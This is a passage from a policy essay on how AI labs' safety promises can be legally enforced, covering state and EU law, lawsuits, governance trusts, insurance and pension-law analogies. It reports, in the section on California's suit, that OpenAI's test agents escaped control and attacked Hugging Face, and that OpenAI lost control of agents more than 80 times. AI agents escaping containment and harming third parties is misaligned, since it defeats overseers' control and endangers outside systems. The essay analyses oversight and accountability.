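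Outsiders will also struggle to discover most breaches. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030 to check whether developers had followed their own rules, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators removed that requirement. The final law relies more on employees. It bars companies from punishing certain staff who report violations or serious dangers to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report problems internally. These protections could matter a great deal, because employees may be the only people who know that a lab skipped a test.

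### A fine worth eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 works out at roughly $128,000 a minute. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is therefore

**$1,000,000 ÷ $128,000 ≈ 8 minutes of revenue.**

The company would have to be fined the maximum for 170 violations to owe 1 percent of that quarter's revenue. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a prosecutor might argue that each missing test or each day of noncompliance counts separately. Even so, a few such fines would not deter a lab that expected to earn $100 million by releasing a model a month early.

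A finding that a lab broke the law may matter more than the fine itself, because it could worry business customers, help other plaintiffs and strengthen the case for stricter rules. In the earlier calculation, these effects reduce the yearly value of being trusted, which can hurt a healthy company far more than a one-time penalty. But they depend on customers and politicians paying attention.

### New York's regulator

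New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and largely copies California's law. Large developers must publish a framework, comply with it and justify any material change within 30 days (DWT, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that amendments signed in March 2026 cut the legislature's original maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum fine for a repeat violation equals about 23 minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

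New York's main advantage is a permanent regulator. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will monitor compliance, and the department can write rules to implement the law. It could use those rules to make companies explain their thresholds and tests precisely enough for someone to check. It might not be able to require particular safeguards, though, because the law mainly concerns transparency.

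Both states define a critical incident narrowly. In New York, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 might not have met either standard. A company could therefore lose control of hundreds of AI agents and still argue that it didn't have to report the incident.

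### Europe's duty to reduce the risk

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring companies to act safely as well as follow their own policies. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test those models, protect them from theft, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine those providers. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

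The maximum fine grows with the company's revenue. For OpenAI, 3 percent of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million. For Anthropic, 3 percent of a year's revenue at its latest quarterly rate would be about $2 billion. Fines that large could outweigh the profit from an early release if the company thought the Commission would impose them.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, define which risks are acceptable and go ahead with a model only if its risks meet that standard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that leaves the code still has to meet the Act's requirements some other way. But when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, no stricter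 rule applied in its place.

The code still lets companies propose their own thresholds, and regulators may find it hard to prove that a threshold is too lax while the science of testing is young. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies offer in Europe. A lab that keeps its most dangerous model for internal research may have few duties under the Act until it decides to sell the model. SB 53 deals with internal use more directly, though mostly by requiring reports.

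### What Washington could remove or add

The federal government has been trying to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 11, 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal those laws, so agencies would have to persuade a court to block them, or Congress would have to override them. In mid-November 2026, a comprehensive AI bill was before Congress but had not passed, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

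Federal officials have also shown that they can stop a release without relying on a company's promises. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. Lawfare, a legal publication, described the result in October as a licensing system in practice. Such orders work much faster than a lawsuit, but they depend on what officials want at the time, and a government that mainly wanted rapid development could choose not to issue them.

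### Suing over what a lab said

The most serious enforcement case so far relies on older laws. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

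The complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state argues that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, when it was failing to follow its own internal policies. Those assurances described what OpenAI said it was already doing, so a court can compare them with the company's records. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on a promise, because it concerns the danger OpenAI allegedly created.

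OpenAI's spokesman said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major lab had identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI gave a false assurance. Holtzclaw (2026) reports in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that the company has also promised stricter controls, including more isolated test environments and less internet access. The state wants a court to order changes, which would turn some of those voluntary measures into legal duties.

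The unfair competition law sets a basic penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, but courts may count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. A lab that broke this old consumer law could therefore owe hundreds of times more than it would for a single breach of SB 53.

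Getting the evidence is harder. California subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In its complaint, the state says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a state government has this much trouble finding out what happened, an ordinary party relying on a lab's promise has little chance of doing so.

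Other states are using similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, and four of its ten claims concern deceptive or unfair trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Florida asked for a temporary injunction in September (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The case is about harm to ChatGPT's users, who are easier to identify than the victims of a future catastrophe. Naming Altman also puts pressure on him personally, and he would still have something to lose if OpenAI became insolvent.

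Private groups have a narrower route. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits ask a California court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs can seek a court order but can't collect penalties, and they must have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can sometimes meet that requirement by spending money responding to conduct it objects to. The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' warnings about catastrophe, so the suit may lead other executives to say less about danger.

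### Why the right to revise protects a company

To prove that a broken promise was deceptive, plaintiffs must usually show that the company never meant to keep it, or that the company misled people about its current behavior. A company that meant to keep a promise when it made it and later changed its mind has not lied about its intentions.

A promise is harder to enforce when the company has clearly reserved the right to revise it. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and a living document, so it can argue that no reasonable reader would have taken the promise to pause as permanent. General Motors won its case against its retirees with a similar clause, even though its booklets had promised health insurance for life. Critics could answer that Anthropic's employees described the policy as binding, but a court would probably give more weight to the published text.

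Privacy law shows how far regulators can enforce a voluntary promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has long treated a false statement in a company's privacy policy as deception. Facebook settled such charges in 2012 by accepting a binding order, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating it. The FTC has also limited how companies can revise these policies. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, for applying a looser privacy policy to information that customers had given under a stricter one.

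That principle resembles the protection of earned pensions, since the customers had already handed over something in reliance on the old terms. It is harder to apply to AI safety because most of the people a safety promise protects have given the lab nothing, and a promise about a future model concerns something that doesn't exist yet. Customers who bought a lab's services because of its safety policy would have a better argument, but only about the period before the lab announced a change to that policy.

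### What investors can claim

Securities law covers safety promises only if they matter to the value of a company's shares. Investors who sue over ordinary public statements must generally show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly about something important, and that they lost money as a result. But investors can hold a company liable for an important false statement in the document it files when it first sells shares to the public, even if the statement was an honest mistake.

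Vague statements of ideals rarely support a legal claim. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard shareholders brought after the chief executive violated the company's ethics code, because such codes express aspirations. A court would probably treat a lab's statement that it "takes safety seriously" the same way, but not a statement that it tested a particular model for a particular danger.

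Anthropic's warnings to investors also protect it. If a company has told shareholders that its safety work may fall behind its models, it is harder to sue when that happens. It would still be liable if it warned that a failure might happen when it already had.

Even a successful shareholder suit compensates investors rather than people harmed by the model. If a safety scandal cuts a lab's share price from $100 to $90, an investor with 1,000 shares might recover up to $10,000. Shareholders also have no loss to claim if breaking a safety promise raises profits.

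### Anthropic's trust

Some labs have tried to build restraint into their legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people the company affects. But the directors decide how to strike that balance, and courts rarely overturn an informed decision made without a conflict of interest.

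The public can't sue to enforce the duty. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue only if they own at least 2 percent of the company's shares, which would cost about $20 billion at a $1 trillion valuation. Once the shares are listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough. A listing therefore makes it easier for a safety-minded investor to challenge the board, but it also adds pressure for profit.

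Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Outside investors can't easily override them. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Many of the founders and employees care about safety, but a long pause could reduce the value of their shares.

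He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and thinks it looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. The trust could replace directors who ignored the Responsible Scaling Policy, but nobody outside the company can make it do so. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even though the trust already existed.

### OpenAI's foundation and the suit over its founding

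OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and restructured in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now appoints the board of the business, a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted several conditions.

Two of those conditions go further than anything in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's safety committee can also order extra safeguards or stop a model's release, even if the model is within the framework's limits. OpenAI can't drop these conditions by publishing a new policy, because it agreed to them with officials who can take it to court.

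The conditions still depend on people close to the company. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, and officials can act only on what they discover. The Hugging Face attack came nine months after the restructuring and involved models still being tested, so the power to block releases would not have prevented it.

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued to enforce its original promises. He argued that its leaders had taken his money for a charity that would develop AI for everyone's benefit and then turned it into a business. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring, but she later allowed the case to go to trial in spring 2026. The suit has not undone the restructuring, and the Foundation and OpenAI Group were both defendants in California's case that November.

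Musk was unusual among people seeking to enforce a promise because he could afford years of litigation and also owned a rival lab. Shortly before the trial, OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate "anti-competitive" behavior by him and his associates, ArcaMax reports. A rival's claims may be true, but it is unreliable as a protector of the public interest because it may sue or settle for reasons unrelated to safety. Partly for that reason, charity law usually leaves enforcement to attorneys general. Donors have only limited rights to sue, and members of the public generally have none.

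## Which pension protections could bind an AI lab?

The pension protections most likely to work for an AI lab are those that take effect before anything goes wrong, such as resources set aside and rules that bind every competitor. Insurance and creditors' rights would help less, because they mainly compensate people after a loss, and money could not repair some of the losses AI might cause.

### Where the comparison breaks down

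A retired worker whose employer misses ten payments of $45 can sue for $450 plus interest, which makes up the loss. If a lab promises to withhold any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon and then releases one, it owes nobody a particular sum at that point, and experts may disagree about whether the model could provide that help. If someone does use the model to start an epidemic, money cannot make up for the deaths.

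Insurance and priority in bankruptcy work only when a sum of money is owed. They can cover compensation for a cyberattack, but not a general promise to keep risks low. Other protections require only something an outsider can count, such as the chips reserved for safety research or the days a lab waits before using a model. But a lab can keep a countable promise and still be dangerous, for example by giving its safety researchers all the chips it promised and ignoring what they find.

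A pension is also worth the same to a retiree whatever other employers do, but the value of one lab's pause depends on the kind of danger. Suppose two labs each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this year. If one pauses, the total risk falls from about 4 percent to 2 percent. But suppose the danger comes only from whichever lab reaches a certain capability first, and the careful lab would get there first with a 2 percent chance of disaster. If it pauses and a careless rival gets there instead with a 4 percent chance, the pause has doubled the risk.

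Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how each lab might prefer that everyone slow down but fears doing so alone. That fear can be reasonable, but labs also have an incentive to exaggerate it because it excuses them from expensive promises. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for its rivals to do something similar. The excuse also works better for promises to stop than for other promises. For example, a lab that protects its model weights poorly makes theft easier, however careless its rivals are.

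Amodei argues that one company's example can change the others. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. He is not a neutral source, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some recruits may name a practice mainly to show that they fit in. But if Amodei is partly right, a promise that only one lab keeps can do some good.

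### Computing power held in trust

Pension trusts protected workers because employers paid in while they could afford to and couldn't easily take the money back. The AI version would be a reserve of money or computing power for safety work, controlled by people the lab can't dismiss.

Suppose a lab pays $10 billion a year for 1,000 units of computing power and has pledged 20 percent of them, or 200 units, to safety research. Its revenue then falls, leaving it $1.5 billion short for the year. The quickest remedy is to take 150 units from the safety researchers and sell them to customers at cost.

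| | Bare pledge | Published framework | Ring-fenced reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units left for safety in the first year | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| What the lab must do | Nothing | Publish the change and a reason | Find $1.5 billion elsewhere |
| Who can prevent the cut | Nobody outside the lab | Nobody, if the lab changes the framework | The trustees |
| Units in the second year if the shortage lasts | Whatever the lab chooses | Whatever the lab chooses | None, unless the lab pays in again |

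If the lab had only made a pledge, outsiders might never learn of the cut. If it had written the pledge into the framework that California requires it to follow, they would learn of the cut, but the lab could still lower the figure from 20 percent to 5 percent. If it ignored the framework instead of lowering the figure, it would risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation to save $1.5 billion.

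In the third column, the lab paid $2 billion into a trust while business was good, and the trust bought a year of computing power from an outside supplier. The researchers therefore keep all 200 units for a year. If the trustees expected a long shortage and the contract allowed it, they could provide 100 units a year for two years instead. Meanwhile the lab must borrow, cut other spending or postpone its next model.

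A reserve makes a cash crisis more likely, since the lab could have covered the whole shortage if it had kept the $2 billion. The trustees would also have to decide what to hold. Cash would buy less computing power if prices rose, and chips bought today may soon be outdated. Capacity in the lab's own data centers would be a poor choice because the trust could lose it if the lab failed, just as a pension fund invested heavily in the employer's shares loses its value when workers most need it.

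A reserve also can't make the lab act on what its researchers find. In the example, the lab still controls the other 800 units and could use them to train a model the safety team had warned against.

### Changing a promise, and pleading hardship

An employer can stop offering new pension credit but can't cut pensions that workers have already earned. Under the nearest equivalent for AI, the safeguards a lab had promised when it began training a model would stay in force for as long as anyone used that model. The lab could loosen its promises only for models it hadn't started training.

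That rule alone would not have saved Anthropic's promise to pause, because the company weakened only its promises about future models. To protect such a promise, the law would have to require the company to get someone else's consent before weakening it. A union can consent on behalf of its members, but the public would need a regulator or an independent panel to do so.

The consent requirement could also keep bad rules in place. Applying it only to changes that loosen a promise would help, but a single revision can loosen one part and tighten another, as Anthropic's change to its weapons threshold did in May 2026. A panel reviewing that change would have had to decide which part mattered more.

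Advance notice is easier to arrange. California gives a lab 30 days to publish a material change after making it. If the law instead required 30 days' notice before the change, critics could object while the old rule still applied.

A lab might still have a good reason to ask for relief from a required safeguard. Employers that want to end an underfunded pension plan must prove their distress to someone else, while OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival's conduct justifies weaker safeguards. A similar rule for AI would require a lab to show a regulator either that it couldn't pay for the safeguard or that a rival had made it pointless. A regulator with access to every lab could judge the second claim better than any single company could.

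The regulator would have to work much faster than Britain's pension regulator, which took nearly two years to reach a settlement over BHS. The lab could keep its safeguards in place until the decision, so delay would mostly hurt the lab. But if the lab was right that a rival was reckless, a slow decision could also increase the danger to the public.

### Trustees who can see inside

Trustees can't enforce a promise if they don't know what the lab is doing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in October to let an outside body, METR, assess its models and safety practices. The following month, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, the kind of acceleration that Anthropic's own policy treats as a danger sign.

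Amodei wants the law to require every frontier lab to give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators could then check whether safeguards worked as the lab described. But disclosure did little for workers whose pension plans were already failing, and evaluators who can only write reports would have the same weakness.

To act more like a strong pension trustee, the evaluator would need secure funding and a regulator who could stop the lab. Amodei's plan would supply the regulator by letting the government block the public release, training or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. He wants a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this power but thinks disputed judgments are unavoidable while the science of measuring AI risk is so young.

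### When insurance makes a lab careless

Compulsory insurance would make a lab pay in advance for some of the harm it might cause. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that such insurance can also make companies safer if insurers inspect them, charge more for dangerous conduct and refuse to cover those that ignore their standards. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in this conclusion.

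Suppose a lab has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $15 billion of damage, for which it would be fully liable. Extra safety work costing $100 million a year would cut that chance to 1 percent. The work prevents an average of $150 million of damage a year, so it is worth doing. The table shows how much the lab itself would save.

| Lab's assets | No insurance | Insurance at a flat premium | Insurance priced by risk |
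|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $150 million, so it does the work | Nothing, so it skips the work | $150 million, so it does the work |
| $1 billion | $10 million, so it skips the work | Nothing, so it skips the work | $150 million, so it does the work |

Flat-rate insurance creates moral hazard at the rich lab, which would otherwise have paid for its own accidents. The poor lab had little reason to be careful even without insurance, because it could lose only $1 billion. A premium based on risk gives both labs a reason to do the work. But even after the work, the fair premium would be $150 million a year, which the poor lab might not be able to afford.

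Trout estimates that insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. In 2025 he thought a sudden liability of that size could bankrupt many AI startups, though not Google or Microsoft. Anthropic has since raised more than enough to cover it. Even in 2025, Trout doubted that limited assets were the main problem. He guessed that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would act much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

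He gives more weight to the race for market share and to rivals' ability to use safety research that another company paid for. He thinks an insurer could help with both problems, but only if lawmakers design the requirement carefully.

A poorly designed law might require many companies to carry $100 million of insurance, with broad exclusions. At Anthropic's latest quarterly rate, $100 million is about 13 hours of revenue. Trout expects that insurers would compete to win customers and collect data without studying the danger closely. The largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, so no outsider would examine them.

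Trout would prefer that a single specialized insurer cover a few major developers against catastrophes. It could work like American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and uses the results to set premiums. Ideally, the AI insurer would be a mutual, owned by the labs it covers. Each lab would then have a reason to watch the others, because it would help pay for their accidents.

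Such an insurer could still have the wrong incentives if labs were liable only when they were at fault. Courts often judge fault by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry might save money by keeping standards low. Trout therefore favors strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Amodei wants to keep liability based on fault, which could weaken the kind of insurer Trout recommends.

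Insurers also have to worry about many claims arriving at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three companies' models account for more than 80 percent of business deployments, so a fault in one model could affect thousands of customers. They think insurers could work together to offer businesses billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030. For dangers such as biological weapons or a loss of control, they suggest special arrangements that might include a mutual for developers, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop.

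A catastrophe bond raises money for victims before a disaster happens. Investors earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. The money would be available to victims even if the lab had gone bankrupt, but the investors would have no obvious way to make the lab safer. A lab could instead post a performance bond, a deposit that it would lose if it broke a stated promise. A regulator would then not have to collect a fine from a failing company, but someone would still have to decide whether the lab had broken its promise.

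Trout expects national compensation funds to produce the worst moral hazard. The US fund for oil spills, for example, gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. An AI fund financed by a fixed tax on each chip would likewise charge careful and careless labs the same rate. He considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

A free government guarantee would create a similar problem, so Trout suggests that the government charge labs a premium based on the risk they create. Where the danger is human extinction, the premium would work only as a tax on risk, because nobody would be left to compensate.

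### Owners, lenders and model weights

American pension law makes companies under common ownership liable for each other's pension debts. A similar rule for AI would let people harmed by xAI make claims against SpaceX too. It would add little at Anthropic, which has no parent company.

The British approach could cover more people, because liability depends on what a person did and gained as well as on who owns the company. It might apply to a major investor who pressed for a dangerous release and then sold their stake at a profit. Applying it to every small shareholder would make it much harder for labs to raise money, including money for safety. Like insurance, this kind of liability works best when someone can put a price on the harm.

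If an AI lab went bankrupt, its creditors might sell its model weights to a careless buyer, a problem that pension law never had to solve. Suppose the highest bid is $40 billion, but the best offer from a buyer able to maintain the safeguards is $25 billion. A law that restricted the sale to approved buyers would cost the creditors $15 billion. Lenders would probably charge labs more to cover that risk, just as critics of Canada's pension priority rule warned that lenders would charge companies with pension plans more.

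That may be justified, because nobody can recall weights once they have spread. During the bankruptcy, the lab should also pay for guarding them before it pays ordinary debts. Because it might have no money left by then, the lab would need to set aside enough beforehand to guard the weights until a regulator approved a buyer or ordered their destruction.

### Rules for every lab

Most of these protections would put a lab at a disadvantage if its rivals didn't have them. In July 2026, employees across the industry published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier," asking the government to prepare for that problem. It had 1,134 signatures on the day of publication, including Amodei's, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

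According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories wanted help building the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In its statement of support, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI accepted that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world needs to slow it. Tools that let labs verify each other's conduct could make a joint slowdown possible, because no lab would have to rely on a rival's word.

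The next step was another voluntary agreement, the September accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covered internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves." The accord gave competitors a common set of promises that no law required them to keep.

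Amodei's November plan would legally require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait.

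Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times says the wait is shorter than Amodei recommended because of pressure to satisfy investors and keep pace with rivals. If that is right, a wait that binds every lab could be more than four times as long as the one Anthropic will accept alone.

A waiting period is easier to check than a promise to apply "adequate" safeguards, but whether a lab has complied can still be disputed. Anthropic's version bars the new model only from research "aimed at improving the capabilities" of future models. Work that makes a model more reliable could serve both safety and capability, so an inspector would need to examine the research as well as the dates.

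Some critics think the plan is too weak. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress, he estimates the delay would be about two weeks. In his model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. These estimates are highly uncertain, but they suggest that restricting how labs use their best models could matter more than postponing one training run.

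Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of models will follow once rapid self-improvement begins. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to only 12 weeks. He wants development to stop. Lifland also wants a pause, followed by negotiations with China, because he thinks safety may require many years and the US lead is much shorter. American pension law could protect American workers without a treaty, but a purely American limit on AI would leave foreign developers free to continue.

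Other critics accuse the large labs of regulatory capture, meaning that they would shape the rules to protect themselves from competition. David Sacks, a White House adviser, argues that big labs can absorb fixed costs that the makers of small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its latest quarterly rate, but half the revenue of a company with sales of $100 million.

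Exempting small developers would reduce that burden. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and alter, so an exemption based only on company size could leave a dangerous gap.

Sacks's objection applies less well to the waiting period, which would hold back the company with the strongest new model while others caught up. Amodei also opposes using a federal law to weaken companies' liability or to override most state laws that are stronger. A company that wanted only to protect itself would probably ask for both.

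Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the separate concern that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. These concerns are a good reason to let an independent agency write the tests and set the waiting period. They are a weaker reason to reject the rules altogether, since large employers also came to support a federal pension law before 1974.

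A law like Amodei's would be harder to avoid than ERISA, because a lab could not escape mandatory testing by promising less. OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed something similar for the most advanced systems. Labs would have shared limits, and a lab would have to prove its safeguards were adequate before crossing the next threshold. Their proposal would bind every lab to the kind of promise that Anthropic thought it could not keep alone.

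Congress had passed none of this by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), who writes for the Cato Institute, reports that members of the new Congress want strict rules, but that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Londono sees this as a chance for a modest law. A compromise might keep the risk assessments and drop the waiting period, even though the waiting period would do more to restrain a lab that fears falling behind.
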